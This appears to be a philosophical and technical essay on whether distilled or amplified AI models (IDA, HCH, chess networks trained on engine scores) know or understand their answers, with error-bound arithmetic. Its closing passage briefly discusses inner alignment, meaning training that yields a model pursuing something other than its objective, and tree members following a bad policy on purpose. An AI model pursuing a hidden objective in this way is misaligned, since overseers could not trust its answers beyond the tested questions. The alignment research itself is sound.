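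The first model faces a different difficulty. In Jekyll's world, Eddington's team still had its plates and measurements when Jekyll read the paper. Miller's thesis is about evidence that other members of the community possess. Once the copies have finished their work and the developer has deleted the record, perhaps nobody possesses the evidence for the 400 metres. The surveys may still exist, but nobody remembers their contents or that the tree relied on them. On a strict reading of the thesis, the developer could then take away the model's knowledge by deleting a file, without touching the model. To avoid this odd result, one would have to say that the evidence need only have existed and produced the answer. That view needs an account of how past evidence can justify a present belief, or how one person's evidence can justify another's belief. Philosophers have developed accounts of both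 in theories of memory and testimony.

### Training as testimony

If Gretchen knows that the bakery is closed and says so, her listener normally comes to know it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the traditional explanation, the transmission view, which has two parts. First, if a speaker knows something and a hearer believes it on the speaker's word, with no reason for doubt, the hearer knows it too. Second, a hearer can know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. If training is a kind of testimony, this view favours the first model, because the copy that guessed had no knowledge to pass on.

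In some versions of the view, the hearer's belief rests on the speaker's own evidence, so the first model's belief would rest on surveys it has never seen. This causes trouble when there are several speakers. Suppose one detective has strong evidence that Steph stole some curry from a restaurant, and another has strong evidence that Seth did. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing them, but their combined evidence does not support that claim. The same could happen to a model that learns from many trees. One tree might support a design because it is cheap, and another, using different estimates, because it is worth its high price.

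It is also unclear whether anyone tells X anything. A copy of H makes an assertion when it answers the copy above it. During training, though, a program compares X's output with the stored answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. According to the assurance view of testimony, telling people something means inviting them to trust you, and they have to recognise the invitation. X recognises no such invitation. This doesn't settle the question, because someone who overhears the remark about the bakery seems to learn as much as the person it was meant for. But the eavesdropper understands what she hears and could decide not to believe it.

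Jennifer Lackey gives the example of Quinn, who is so infatuated with Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn. Kevin knows this, but Lackey denies that Quinn does, because Quinn would have believed it however much evidence there was that Kevin was lying. X is much like Quinn. If the tree had consistently worked with 900 metres instead of 400, training would have fitted X to those answers just as readily. A network may fail to learn a stray answer that clashes with thousands of others, and in experiments by Slocum and colleagues absurd claims took hold less firmly. But this resistance protects X only from mistakes that fit badly with the rest of its data, not from a mistake that runs through all of the tree's answers.

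Young children believe most of what their parents say, and most philosophers want to say that they learn from it. Sanford Goldberg, whose view Miller discusses, argues that children don't need to filter what they hear as carefully as adults do, because their parents protect them from misleading reports. Developers could protect X similarly by checking the tree's answers before training. Goldberg also thinks the process that forms a belief can extend into other people's minds. If so, the developers' checks would help justify what X believes.

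Training might also pass on knowledge that the speaker does not have. Lackey's best-known case against the transmission view is about Stella, a schoolteacher and devout creationist. Stella knows the scientific evidence is against her and thinks she has a duty to teach what it supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this and so does not know it, but her pupils seem to learn it from her. Lackey concludes that it matters whether a speaker's statements are reliable, not whether she believes them.

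Paul Faulkner replies that somebody further up the chain did know, such as whoever wrote one of Stella's books. In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel try to rule out this reply with an example. Three physicists hold a religious belief that would be false if a certain particle existed. One of them observes the particle and reports it in *Nature*. The other two referee the paper, repeat the experiment and confirm the result. All three keep their faith and do not believe the result. Stella then teaches it to a physics class. If her pupils come to know that the particle exists, they have learned it through a chain in which no individual knew it. Tyler Burge says that in such cases the chain as a whole has the knowledge. Carter and Nickel suspect that this is dogmatic. People can learn from an instrument that prints its readings in plain English, and nobody supposes that the instrument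 has to know what it prints.

These cases are relevant to trees whose copies each handle only a fragment, and to trees whose root doubts the conclusion it reports. They suggest that such a tree could produce knowledge even if no copy in it knew the answer. But they loosen only the requirements on the speaker, not those on the hearer. Stella's pupils understand a sentence, realise that their teacher is presenting it as true, and accept it. X does none of this while it trains. A language model that reads the tree's report in its prompt is a better candidate for the hearer, because it can at least compare the report with other information before it answers.

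### Training as memory

People often still know things after forgetting how they learned them. In one of Goldman's examples, Sally reads in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. A year later she still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has come across no further evidence. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified and, if true, is knowledge. In a second version, she read it in the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, and has forgotten that too. Goldman thinks her belief is then unjustified, even though everything in her mind now might be the same as in the first version.

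The two Sallys closely resemble the two models, because the members of each pair are alike inside and differ only in a source that has since disappeared. If Goldman is right that the past can make this difference, it is not absurd to say that two models with identical weights differ in what they know.

Some philosophers reject Goldman's judgment. Frise, in *Justifying Memory*, defends a time-slice view, on which only a person's present state bears directly on what she has justification to believe. He discusses Thomas Kelly's example of two diners who want to leave a 20% tip. One has a bill of $15.50 and correctly works out that the tip should be $3.10. The other has a bill of $13.50, makes a mistake, and also arrives at $3.10. Both immediately forget the bill. Kelly thinks that only the first is justified in believing that 20% of the bill is $3.10. Frise thinks the two do not differ in justification.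 He argues that before the first diner does the sum, the fact that she will soon reason well does not justify her in believing the answer. He sees no reason to treat past reasoning differently.

One obvious difference is that the past causes our present beliefs and the future doesn't. Frise replies that nobody has explained why justification should follow the direction of causation. It is surprising that he puts the burden of proof on his opponents, since most people who heard the two diners' stories would trust one figure and not the other because of how each diner arrived at it. Frise expects most philosophers to doubt his position.

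The comparison with memory has a bigger problem, whoever is right in this dispute. Sally read the article herself, so her belief was justified when she formed it, and her memory kept it. X never had the evidence about walking distances, so it has nothing to remember. The comparison would work if X and the tree were a single thinker at two times, but X starts as a network with random weights, not as a copy of H.

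The comparison with human memory works better for the later rounds of IDA. By then X is one of the helpers, and the head of the team works out σ⁵(1) from the values 6 and 7 that X supplies. Training then changes the same network so that it gives 3 directly, much like a person who used to work out 7 × 8 by adding and now remembers the answer. Owain Evans, an AI researcher who has written about truthfulness in language models, suspects that people develop expertise in a similar way, acquiring quick intuitions through long practice at slow, explicit reasoning. He compares this to training a fast process on the results of a slower one. Even so, X supplied 6 and 7 in separate runs and something else put them together, so the earlier X had some of the evidence but never the whole argument.

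### Whether the model weighed anything

If only the present state matters, as Frise holds, the two models must be equally justified, since they have the same weights. Whether both are justified or neither is depends on what evidence they have now and how they use it. Philosophers distinguish between having good evidence for a belief and holding the belief because of that evidence. A juror may have heard conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty but believe it only because she dislikes his face. Her belief is not justified, even though her evidence supports it.

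Evans draws a similar distinction for language models. If a model immediately answers yes when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, it has almost certainly not gone through the proof. It answers yes because its training texts state that the theorem is true and because later training taught it to favor the kinds of sources that tend to be right. It may then give good arguments for the answer, but they are not why it gave that answer. Reasoning that a model writes out before answering is more likely to determine the answer, but does not always do so. Evans adds that people are often in the same position, since few of the many who can state the theorem have read the proof.

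Evans does not dismiss a model that answers at once as a parrot, because it draws on many people's answers and gives some more weight than others, which can make it more accurate than most of those people. He also mentions three ways a model might weigh evidence without writing anything down. It could recognise a good answer by intuition, as an expert does. It could reason internally in a single run, although GPT-4 struggled to say which of two people was born first when the years were close. Or it could work out a conclusion during training, while compressing the facts that support it. Evans called parts of this speculative, and he was writing about models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so the limits he describes may have changed, though his distinction still applies.

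A distilled model comparing two transit designs might weigh the cost of each against the number of people it would serve, or it might pick one because it resembles designs that the tree picked. Both methods could give the same answers on most questions, and a model that used the second might still write an excellent defence of its choice. That defence would not be the reason for the choice, just as the arguments for Fermat's theorem that a model produces after it has answered are not the reason for its answer. One could test which method the model uses by changing a single cost estimate, or a single line of its written reasoning, and checking whether its choice changes when it should.

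The answer of 400 metres is more like the answer about Fermat. Nothing in the question supports it, and X did not train on the surveys. X's only possible evidence is how well the figure fits with the other things it has learned. So if only present evidence counts, both models may have little justification, including the one whose tree did the work.

### Training as building an instrument

Reliabilism is more favorable to the two models. On this view, X does not need to have the surveys, or any evidence it could cite, as long as it generally gets such questions right. Training would then be more like calibrating a thermometer than teaching a pupil, since a thermometer can be accurate without keeping a record of its calibration.

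Keith Lehrer devised a well-known case against this kind of view. A surgeon implants a device in the head of a man named Truetemp without his knowledge. The device measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. Truetemp never asks himself why he thinks about the temperature so often. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. His belief comes from a very reliable process, but Lehrer denies that he knows the temperature, because he has no reason to think his belief is correct.

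Like Truetemp, X got its ability through somebody else's work and has no idea why its answers are good. But the Truetemp case is persuasive partly because of facts that don't hold for X. Truetemp is an adult who should know that people cannot sense the temperature to the degree, so he ought to distrust the figures that come into his head. X has no such reason to distrust its answers. Truetemp's device is also foreign to the rest of his mind, and some reliabilists would exclude it because they require a belief to come from an ability that belongs to the thinker's own character. X's way of finding σᵏ(x) makes up almost everything X can do, so it is not an addition to an existing mind. One can therefore agree with Lehrer that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature and still think that X knows. Those who think knowledge always requires some grasp of one's own reasons will deny that either of them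 knows.

Reliabilism also has to say which process it is talking about. Any belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, some of them reliable and others not. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman call this the generality problem. For two models with the same weights, the choice of description settles the question:

| Description of the process that produced "400 metres" | First model | Second model |
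|---|---|---|
| Giving this one stored figure | Always right | Always right |
| Giving stored figures about travel | Equally reliable in both | Equally reliable in both |
| Learning a figure from a copy that read the surveys | Reliable | Does not apply |
| Learning a figure from a copy that guessed | Does not apply | Unreliable |

The first description is too narrow, because it would make any true answer that a model always repeats justified. The second covers only what happens inside the model and gives both models the same status. The last two include the tree, as Goldberg's extended processes would, and give the models different statuses. Miller thinks reliabilists have no good reason to exclude what happens outside the believer's own mind, since they already accept that the causes of a belief matter and that the believer may know nothing about them. This seems right for a stored figure.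 X arrived at 400 metres only by adjusting to the tree's answers, so the quality of the process depends almost entirely on what the tree did.

### Questions the tree never answered

In use, X will mostly receive questions that no tree has answered. Suppose X has to find σ⁵(1) for a permutation that nobody has seen before. No copy has given the answer, so there is no testimony. Nobody has known the answer and then forgotten how they knew it, so there is nothing for memory to preserve. The tree would have found the answer if someone had run it, but that does not justify X's answer. Frise's diner is not justified in believing that the tip is $3.10 just because she is about to work it out, and X's case is weaker still, because nobody is going to run the tree.

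Any justification must therefore come from how X deals with the question. X is better placed here than it was with the 400 metres, because it has the whole permutation in front of it and those values settle the answer. The root in the worked example had only a single lookup of its own and two numbers it had not checked. But having the facts is not enough. A person who reads Euclid's axioms has premises that settle every theorem in his books, but she is not justified in believing all the theorems until she sees how they follow, or at least has a dependable way of getting from the axioms to the theorems. X has such a way if its answers are usually right and change when the relevant values change. It may have no evidence that its method is a good one, and some evidentialists would say that this rules out knowledge. A reliabilist would be satisfied as long as X's errors are rare enough.

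For questions of this sort, it hardly matters whether the tree worked out the answers. Suppose the copies had guessed the millions of answers that X trained on, and by coincidence every guess was right. X would have the same weights and would read a new permutation in the same way. It would be like a pupil who learned long division from a book whose author had guessed all the answers correctly. She was lucky in her textbook, but whether she gets the right answer when she divides 1,521 by 39 depends on how she does the division. If she reliably gets 39, it seems natural to say that she knows it. X likewise has its own justification and doesn't need one from the tree.

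The two designs in a new transit question may give the routes, stops and budgets, which X can weigh for itself, but they don't give the distance people will walk. X supplies the figure of 400 metres from its weights, and that figure is only as well founded as the tree's work on it. If the figure came from a guess, every new verdict that uses it depends partly on the guess, even though no copy ever saw the designs in question. The two models can therefore differ in what they know about designs that neither tree considered. Since their weights are identical, a developer could not find out which model she had by testing it, and would need the record.

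## Knowing the answer and understanding why it is true

Two models with identical weights may differ in what they know about walking distances, because one tree read the surveys and the other guessed. They would not differ in what they understand if understanding depends only on what a thinker can do now. The philosopher Alison Hills defends an account of this kind. To understand why something is true, she holds, is to grasp how it follows from the reasons for it, and grasping this means having a set of abilities:

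1. following someone else's explanation of why it is true
2. explaining in one's own words why it is true
3. drawing the conclusion from the reasons
4. drawing the right conclusion in a similar case, where the reasons are slightly different
5. giving the reasons when told the conclusion
6. giving the right reasons in a similar case

Someone who understands that a bridge is closed to lorries because its beams are weak can also work out that a full coach should not cross it.

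Understanding why an answer is true requires being able to use the explanation as well as repeat it. In an apocryphal story, Max Planck gives the same lecture so often that his chauffeur learns it by heart and delivers it one evening in his place. The chauffeur can repeat every explanation in the lecture, but he cannot use any of them to answer a professor's hard question, so he passes it to Planck, who is posing as his chauffeur.

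Kareem Khalifa doubts that understanding requires any special abilities beyond the reliable thinking that goes into knowing a correct explanation. His standard is stricter for X in one respect, because X would have to know an explanation. On Hills's view, X could get part of the way to understanding just by drawing the right conclusions from the right facts.

### What testimony passes on

Many philosophers think that testimony passes on knowledge more easily than understanding. You can know that a taco truck is open because a friend told you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is much less clear whether her word alone could justify your believing that eating the truck's carne asada is wrong, or that the mural on its side is beautiful. Hills explains the moral case by saying that we want people to see for themselves why an act is wrong, and being told only that it is wrong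 does not enable them to do that.

One reply is that people often pass on explanations as well as answers. A mathematician who is told that 1 lies on a loop of six will immediately understand why σ⁵(1) = 3, but a child told the same thing might only be able to repeat it. So testimony can produce understanding in a hearer who already has most of the necessary abilities, though learning that the answer is 3 takes much less preparation.

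In distillation, X receives no explanations, so this reply does not apply to it. But X practises on millions of questions, and practice is how people usually acquire the abilities that testimony cannot give them. X might therefore gain some understanding of why an answer is right without being told the reasons.

### Whether the tree understands

In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) takes two accounts of group understanding from Kenneth Boyd. On the deflationary account, a group understands why something is true if all or most of its members do. On the inflationary account, the group's understanding does not depend only on its members' understanding.

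The tree does badly on the deflationary account. Each helper understands only its own part. The root understands a little more, since it can explain how 3 follows from the two reports and its own lookup, and it would have answered differently if the reports had differed. But it never sees the whole route from 1 to 3.

The inflationary account is more promising, because the whole tree has abilities that no single copy has. If the values in the table change, running the tree again gives the new answer. The tree could also list every step, though it would need either the record or a new round of questions. Each step has a copy that grasps it, and the root grasps how the reports combine.

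One objection is that understanding is supposed to involve seeing how the reasons fit together, and no copy sees that for the whole problem. If 31 people each check one line of a proof and trust the others for the rest, someone understands each line, but perhaps nobody notices that the proof uses the same idea throughout. Similarly, no copy in the permutation tree notices that 1 lies on a loop of six. The tree could discover this if H thought to ask how many steps bring 1 back to itself, but H's two identities don't involve that question. Understanding comes in degrees, so this objection shows only that the tree may understand less than one person who has looked at the whole table.

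DuVall argues that members of a group that understands must also recognise that they depend on one another. DuVall thinks language models cannot do this, and they also lack understanding of their own on the accounts of Hills, Khalifa and Soazig Le Bihan. Copies of H could meet the condition, but a team made up mostly of copies of X probably could not. The condition makes sense for a committee, whose members may fail to pass on what others need if they do not realise that others rely on them. It is less convincing for the tree, where the questions determine who needs what.

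### What training on answers can lose or add

The 2018 X can output only a number, so it can neither follow nor give an explanation. At best, it has the two abilities on Hills's list that consist of drawing conclusions. A distilled language model can write explanations, but they may not be its reasons for answering as it does. Either model may lose the root's understanding of how the answer depends on the subanswers.

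The model may also gain some understanding, because it can consider the whole problem at once. If X learned to find loops, it could identify which values in the table matter. In the permutation of eight numbers, 5 and 8 form a separate loop, so their values don't affect where 1 ends up. No copy in the tree could know this from the facts it had.

### One altered clause

Changing a detail can help show what a model has gained or lost. Suppose a contract requires a firm to deliver €50,000 worth of chairs by 1 June. The buyer may deduct 1% of the price for each day of delay, up to 10%, but days when the port is closed do not count. Another clause lets the buyer cancel if the chairs are more than 14 days late. The chairs arrive on 13 June, after the port has been closed for five days. One helper finds that the chairs were 12 days late, another finds that five of those days do not count, and a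 third finds the rate and the limit. The root works out that seven days count and answers that the buyer may deduct €3,500.

Now suppose the clause about the port also says that closed days are excluded only if the supplier gave written notice, and the supplier gave none. All 12 days then count, the limit applies, and the buyer may deduct €5,000.

| Who answers | Response to the new clause | What they can explain |
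|---|---|---|
| Someone who only heard "€3,500" | Has to ask again | Nothing |
| The helper who reads the port clause | Reports 0 excluded days instead of 5 | Why the days now count, but not what this does to the deduction |
| The root, once the helpers have reported again | €5,000 | How the deduction follows from the reports, but not why the days now count |
| A model that stored the old answer | €3,500 | Nothing that bears on the change |
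| A model that always subtracts port closures | €3,500 | A general rule that no longer applies |
| Someone who understands the whole contract | €5,000 | Why the days count, and that giving notice would have saved the supplier €1,500 |

A change that should make no difference is just as useful. If the original contract had allowed cancellation only after 21 days instead of 14, the deduction would still be €3,500. Someone who understood the contract could say so without recalculating. If a model's answer changed, it would be responding to something other than the reasons for the deduction. But a model using a crude rule will sometimes be right, so a good test would make many changes of both kinds.

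### Chess without search

Chess has the best-studied examples of models that learned from the answers of a slower process. An engine such as Stockfish evaluates a move by searching the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on. Like the tree, it answers one question by answering many smaller ones.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to match the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish. They took positions from 10 million online games and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move. They kept only its estimate of the chance of winning after that move, which gave them 15.3 billion scored moves. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these scores and played the move with the highest predicted score. The data left out the lines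 of play that Stockfish had searched, so the network, like X, learned from answers without a record of how they were reached.

| | Network | Stockfish, 50 ms per move |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| Online rating against bots | 2299 | 2713 |
| Online rating against humans | 2895 | Not reported |

A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network cannot have solved the rest by remembering them. But *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids calling such networks grandmasters, because the ratings come from fast online games or matches between engines, and nobody has tested these networks at the slower pace of classical chess.

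The network also had a weakness caused by information missing from its labels. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves it will take, but Ruoss and colleagues labelled every such position as a 100% chance of winning. A network trained on these labels can recognize a winning position without knowing how to finish the game. In one game, a smaller version played a mate in five when a mate in three was available. Since the network does not remember its earlier moves, it can also switch between winning plans and end up with a draw. For online play, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the best moves when they were all nearly certain to win.

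### Reasons inside the network

The labels left out the reasons for a move, but a network may still infer some of them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a network with search. The network had trained on the results of searches by an earlier version. They ran it without search on 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network could not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook delivers checkmate on the third move, counting each player's moves separately. The rook's move is the reason for the knight's move.

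Jenner and colleagues looked for the third move inside the network in three ways:

- They replaced the network's activity on a single square with its activity from a slightly different position. On the square where the third move would end, in one of the later layers, this lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a 50% chance into 13%. Apart from the first move's square and the square that differed between the positions, even the most sensitive other square would have left it at about 37%.
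- They set to zero one of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control how information passes between squares. In over a tenth of the puzzles, this alone was enough to turn a 50% chance into 18% or less.
- They trained a simple probe to read the third move from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that a network trained only on answers can come to represent part of the reason for them. The evidence comes from difficult puzzles that the network solved, so it may not apply to the network's play in general. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network represented the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. The network also seemed to consider more than one line of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares used in one line, it often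 chose the other. But how it looked ahead varied with the type of position, so it may not have a single general method.

A network can also represent the right reason and still give the wrong answer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. The network still looked ahead in these puzzles, but its last layers favoured safer moves, often over a winning sacrifice. When the researchers altered the network's activity to weaken this bias, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

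They also ran the kind of search that produced the training data. On average, 93.1% of the search went to the winning move, so it would have taught the network the right answer. The network seems to have the reasons but does not draw the conclusion from them, like the juror who ignores conclusive evidence. Drawing the conclusion from the reasons is one of the abilities on Hills's list.

### Altered positions and unfamiliar games

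A newer Leela network failed a test much like the one with the irrelevant clause. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a position in which White's queen can give checkmate at once. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns, which had no part in the checkmate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. They traced the move's low initial probability to the weight the network gave to defence. This was a single position, but a player who understood why the queen's move won would have played it with or without the pawn.

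Miłosz and colleagues measured how well the same network finds longer checkmates:

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (%) | 99.9 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 77.2 | 58.0 |

The network then played against itself without search and learned from the results, which raised its score on checkmates in four to about 81%. Another copy, trained only on puzzles for comparison, went from solving 93.9% of a general set to 96.8%, but its rating in whole games fell by about 258 points. A network can therefore score well on the questions that seem to require the most insight while having a poorer grasp of the game as a whole.

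Other experiments changed the game. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network on the moves Stockfish rated best in ordinary chess. They then entered it in Chess960 and Horde tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns.

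| Game | Legal moves (%) | Network's place among six players |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.92 | 3rd |
| Chess960 | 99.36 | 5th |
| Horde | 95.96 | 6th |

The network nearly always kept to the rules, but its strategy carried over less well against opponents that searched each new position afresh. Against people online, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings.

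There is less evidence that a network can understand something its teacher missed. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that recognised a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down. The network found the only move that saved the game and evaluated the position as a draw. Search can have trouble with fortresses because the stronger side seems to keep its advantage however far ahead the engine looks. A network that takes in the whole board may recognise the pattern directly, but a few chosen examples cannot show how often this happens. Better networks also make search stronger, much as a better X improves H's team in the next round. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new network design raised the rating of Leela's full engine by over 100 points.

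### How far chess resembles the tree

The comparison with chess has the same limit as the one with Go, because a game has rules that define winning, while the tree relies only on H's judgement. Stockfish's scores after 50 milliseconds are only estimates, but anyone can check a forced checkmate. Jenner and colleagues therefore already knew the right third move and could look for it inside the network. In the permutation task, the table also determines every step, so someone could alter X's internal activity in the same way to find out whether it represents the values 6 and 7 on its way to 3.

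When the question is which of two transit designs is better, experimenters would have no agreed list of reasons to look for inside a model. If H overrates cheap designs, the model might understand well why the tree prefers the second design without understanding which design is better. Miłosz and colleagues could improve their network beyond what it had learned from search by letting it play and rewarding it for winning, but a model that learns from the tree's verdicts has no such reward to correct it.

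## How far the tree's reliability carries over to the model

Nobody can score X's choices between transit designs, so a city needs some other reason to rely on them. The obvious one is the tree's reliability. If the tree seldom makes mistakes and X nearly always gives the same answer, then X seldom makes mistakes either. This argument works for questions like those in training, and simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on X's error rate there.

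### Adding two error rates

Take a question at random from the training distribution. Let t be the probability that the tree answers it wrongly, and d the probability that X's answer differs from the tree's. If X is wrong, then either it gave the tree's answer and the tree was wrong, or it gave a different answer. It follows that

P(X is wrong) ≤ t + d

Suppose t = 0.02 and d = 0.03. Out of 10,000 questions, the tree gets about 200 wrong and X differs from it on about 300. X therefore makes at most about 500 mistakes, or 5%, which happens only if it repeats all the tree's mistakes and differs from the tree on 300 questions the tree got right. At best, X corrects all 200 of the tree's mistakes. The other 100 differences are then on questions the tree got right, so if each question has only one right answer, X is wrong at least about 1% of the time.

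The bound holds however X arrives at its answers, whether X is a lookup table or a model that understands the problem. A reliabilist could appeal to it without asking what evidence X has.

Developers can estimate d by putting new questions to both X and the team it learned from. If the two agree on 300 random questions in a row, d is probably below 0.01, since a larger d would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Developers have no similar way to estimate t, because IDA is meant for questions that have no answer key, so they may have only a rough idea of t even when they know d quite precisely.

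### Kinds of question that an average hides

Suppose d is only 0.01, and 1% of the training questions are about ferries. X could then disagree with the tree on every ferry question and on nothing else. If the tree is right about ferries, X would always be wrong about them. More generally, if a kind of question makes up a share w of the total, X's rate of disagreement on that kind can be as high as d/w. With the same d, the rate could be as high as 10% for a kind that makes up a tenth of the questions.

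This matters most when the questions people ask in use differ from those in training. People in a city built on islands might ask about ferries half the time, and X would then be wrong half the time. If no question comes up more than c times as often in use as in training, X's error rate in use is at most c(t + d). With the earlier figures and c = 4, that is 20%. If people ask questions that never came up in training, no such c exists and the bound does not apply.

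Failures on a rare kind of question can also lead to wrong answers on other questions that depend on it. In the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues divided the exponents into five ranges, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63, and drew a fifth of the questions from each. If they had drawn exponents evenly from 2 to 63, only about 3% of the questions would have been about σ² and σ³, and a model could have failed on all of these with little effect on its average. But H splits a question about σ⁶³ into questions about σ³¹, which lead to questions about σ¹⁵, σ⁷ and finally σ³, so most of the answers that depended on those failed questions would have been wrong too.

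Developers could solve the problem by testing each kind of question separately if they knew which kinds to test, but sometimes they would not think of the relevant difference. For example, X might do worse when the same question comes from a bus company instead of a city council.

### Errors over several rounds

In practice X learns from H and several copies of an earlier X, so the mistakes of each model can pass to the next. Suppose that H needs two subanswers for each question, and that the current X gets each of them wrong with probability e. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most 2e. H may also combine two right subanswers badly, and the next X may differ from the team. If these new errors add at most 0.002 per round, the next model's error rate e′ is bounded by

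e′ = 2e + 0.002

Each round covers questions that need one more split than those in the previous round. The bound starts at 0.001 and rises to 0.004, 0.010, 0.022, 0.046, 0.094 and, after six rounds, 0.190. Three more rounds would take it past 1, where it no longer rules anything out.

Counting positions in a full tree gives the same figure. A question in the sixth round rests on 64 simple questions, each with an error probability of 0.001, and on 63 points where someone combined two answers, each with an error probability of 0.002. The total is 0.064 + 0.126 = 0.190. If the errors were independent, the probability of at least one would be about 17%, so the bound is fairly tight when any single error makes the final answer wrong.

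A helper's error often doesn't matter. If one transit design costs 30% more than the other, a helper can misjudge its cost by 2% without changing the verdict. But in the permutation task, a single wrong number nearly always makes the final answer wrong, which is consistent with the slight loss of accuracy at each depth in the 2018 experiments.

A person or model that combines subanswers may also notice that one is wrong. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) tested language models on problems split into parts and found that mistakes in the parts often carried over to the final answer. Sometimes the model recovered, in effect by solving the whole problem itself with the subanswers as extra context. This kind of recovery is least likely on the questions IDA is meant for, because H cannot answer them alone.

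### Voting and checking

H could put each subquestion to three copies of X and take the majority answer. If the copies err independently, at least two of them are wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, or about three in a million when e is 0.001. The next table shows how the bound changes, including a case in which all three copies share half of X's errors.

| Round | One copy | Three copies, independent errors | Three copies, half of errors shared |
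|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.094 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 6 | 0.190 | 0.002 | 0.013 |

If the copies' errors are independent, the bound levels off just above the 0.002 that each round adds. Using three copies adds little computation in IDA, because each round runs only one level of the tree and so needs only three times as many calls to X. But the copies have the same weights, so they will give the same answer to an identically worded question unless some randomness is introduced. If they share all their errors, three copies are no more reliable than one.

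The most striking success of voting so far is on a puzzle. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model chose a single move, and the program sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

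1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Without voting, a model that is right 99% of the time would probably fail within about a hundred moves. With k = 3, the formula gives it a 34% chance of making all the moves correctly, and with k = 4, a 99% chance. In the actual run with k = 3, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that erred on about one move in a thousand, completed the puzzle without a mistake.

The formula requires independent samples and a p above one half. When Meyerson and colleagues looked at the first two votes on each move, they found more moves with two wrong votes than independence would predict. Throwing out very long or badly formatted answers removed some of these. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. The experimenters had also told the model which strategy to follow, so it only had to carry out each step.

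If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, adding votes makes the wrong answer more certain to win. This can happen in a tree of copies of H wherever H has a misconception, because every copy shares it. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that propose several next steps and then choose one. Repetition can turn a weak preference for good steps into a reliable one, but only if a good step is among the proposals and the preference is better than chance at every point.

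A check that does not rely on X's opinion avoids this problem. In the 2018 task of finding distances between points in a network, H asked X for the first point on the route from x to y, then looked up whether that point was next to x. If it wasn't, H returned a question mark instead of a distance. This caught only some of the mistakes, because a point can be next to x but lie on a longer route.

Even an incomplete check can keep the error bound low. If H catches a share r of the wrong subanswers and replaces them with right ones, the bound becomes e′ = 2(1 − r)e + 0.002. With r = 0.75, it never exceeds 0.004, however many rounds there are. With r = 0.25, it keeps growing, but reaches only 0.053 after six rounds, compared with 0.190 without the check. With two subquestions, the bound levels off only if r is above 0.5. It is hard to say whether r would be that high for a transit question. H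 might well notice a cost estimate far outside the range of similar projects, but not one that is too low because all such estimates tend to be too low.

### A good target and a model that aims at it

These bounds apply only to questions from the training distribution. Many models would give the same answers to those questions but different answers to others. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, divides the resulting worry into two questions. *Outer alignment* is about whether we would like a model that pursued its training objective, and *inner alignment* is about whether training produces a model that pursues that objective.

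When X learns by imitation, the objective leads in the limit to HCH, so outer alignment depends on whether HCH is good to imitate. Hubinger is fairly hopeful, because HCH consists entirely of people and its designers can influence what those people do. But the people might follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose, and ideas might take hold in the tree because they spread easily rather than because anyone judged them to be right.

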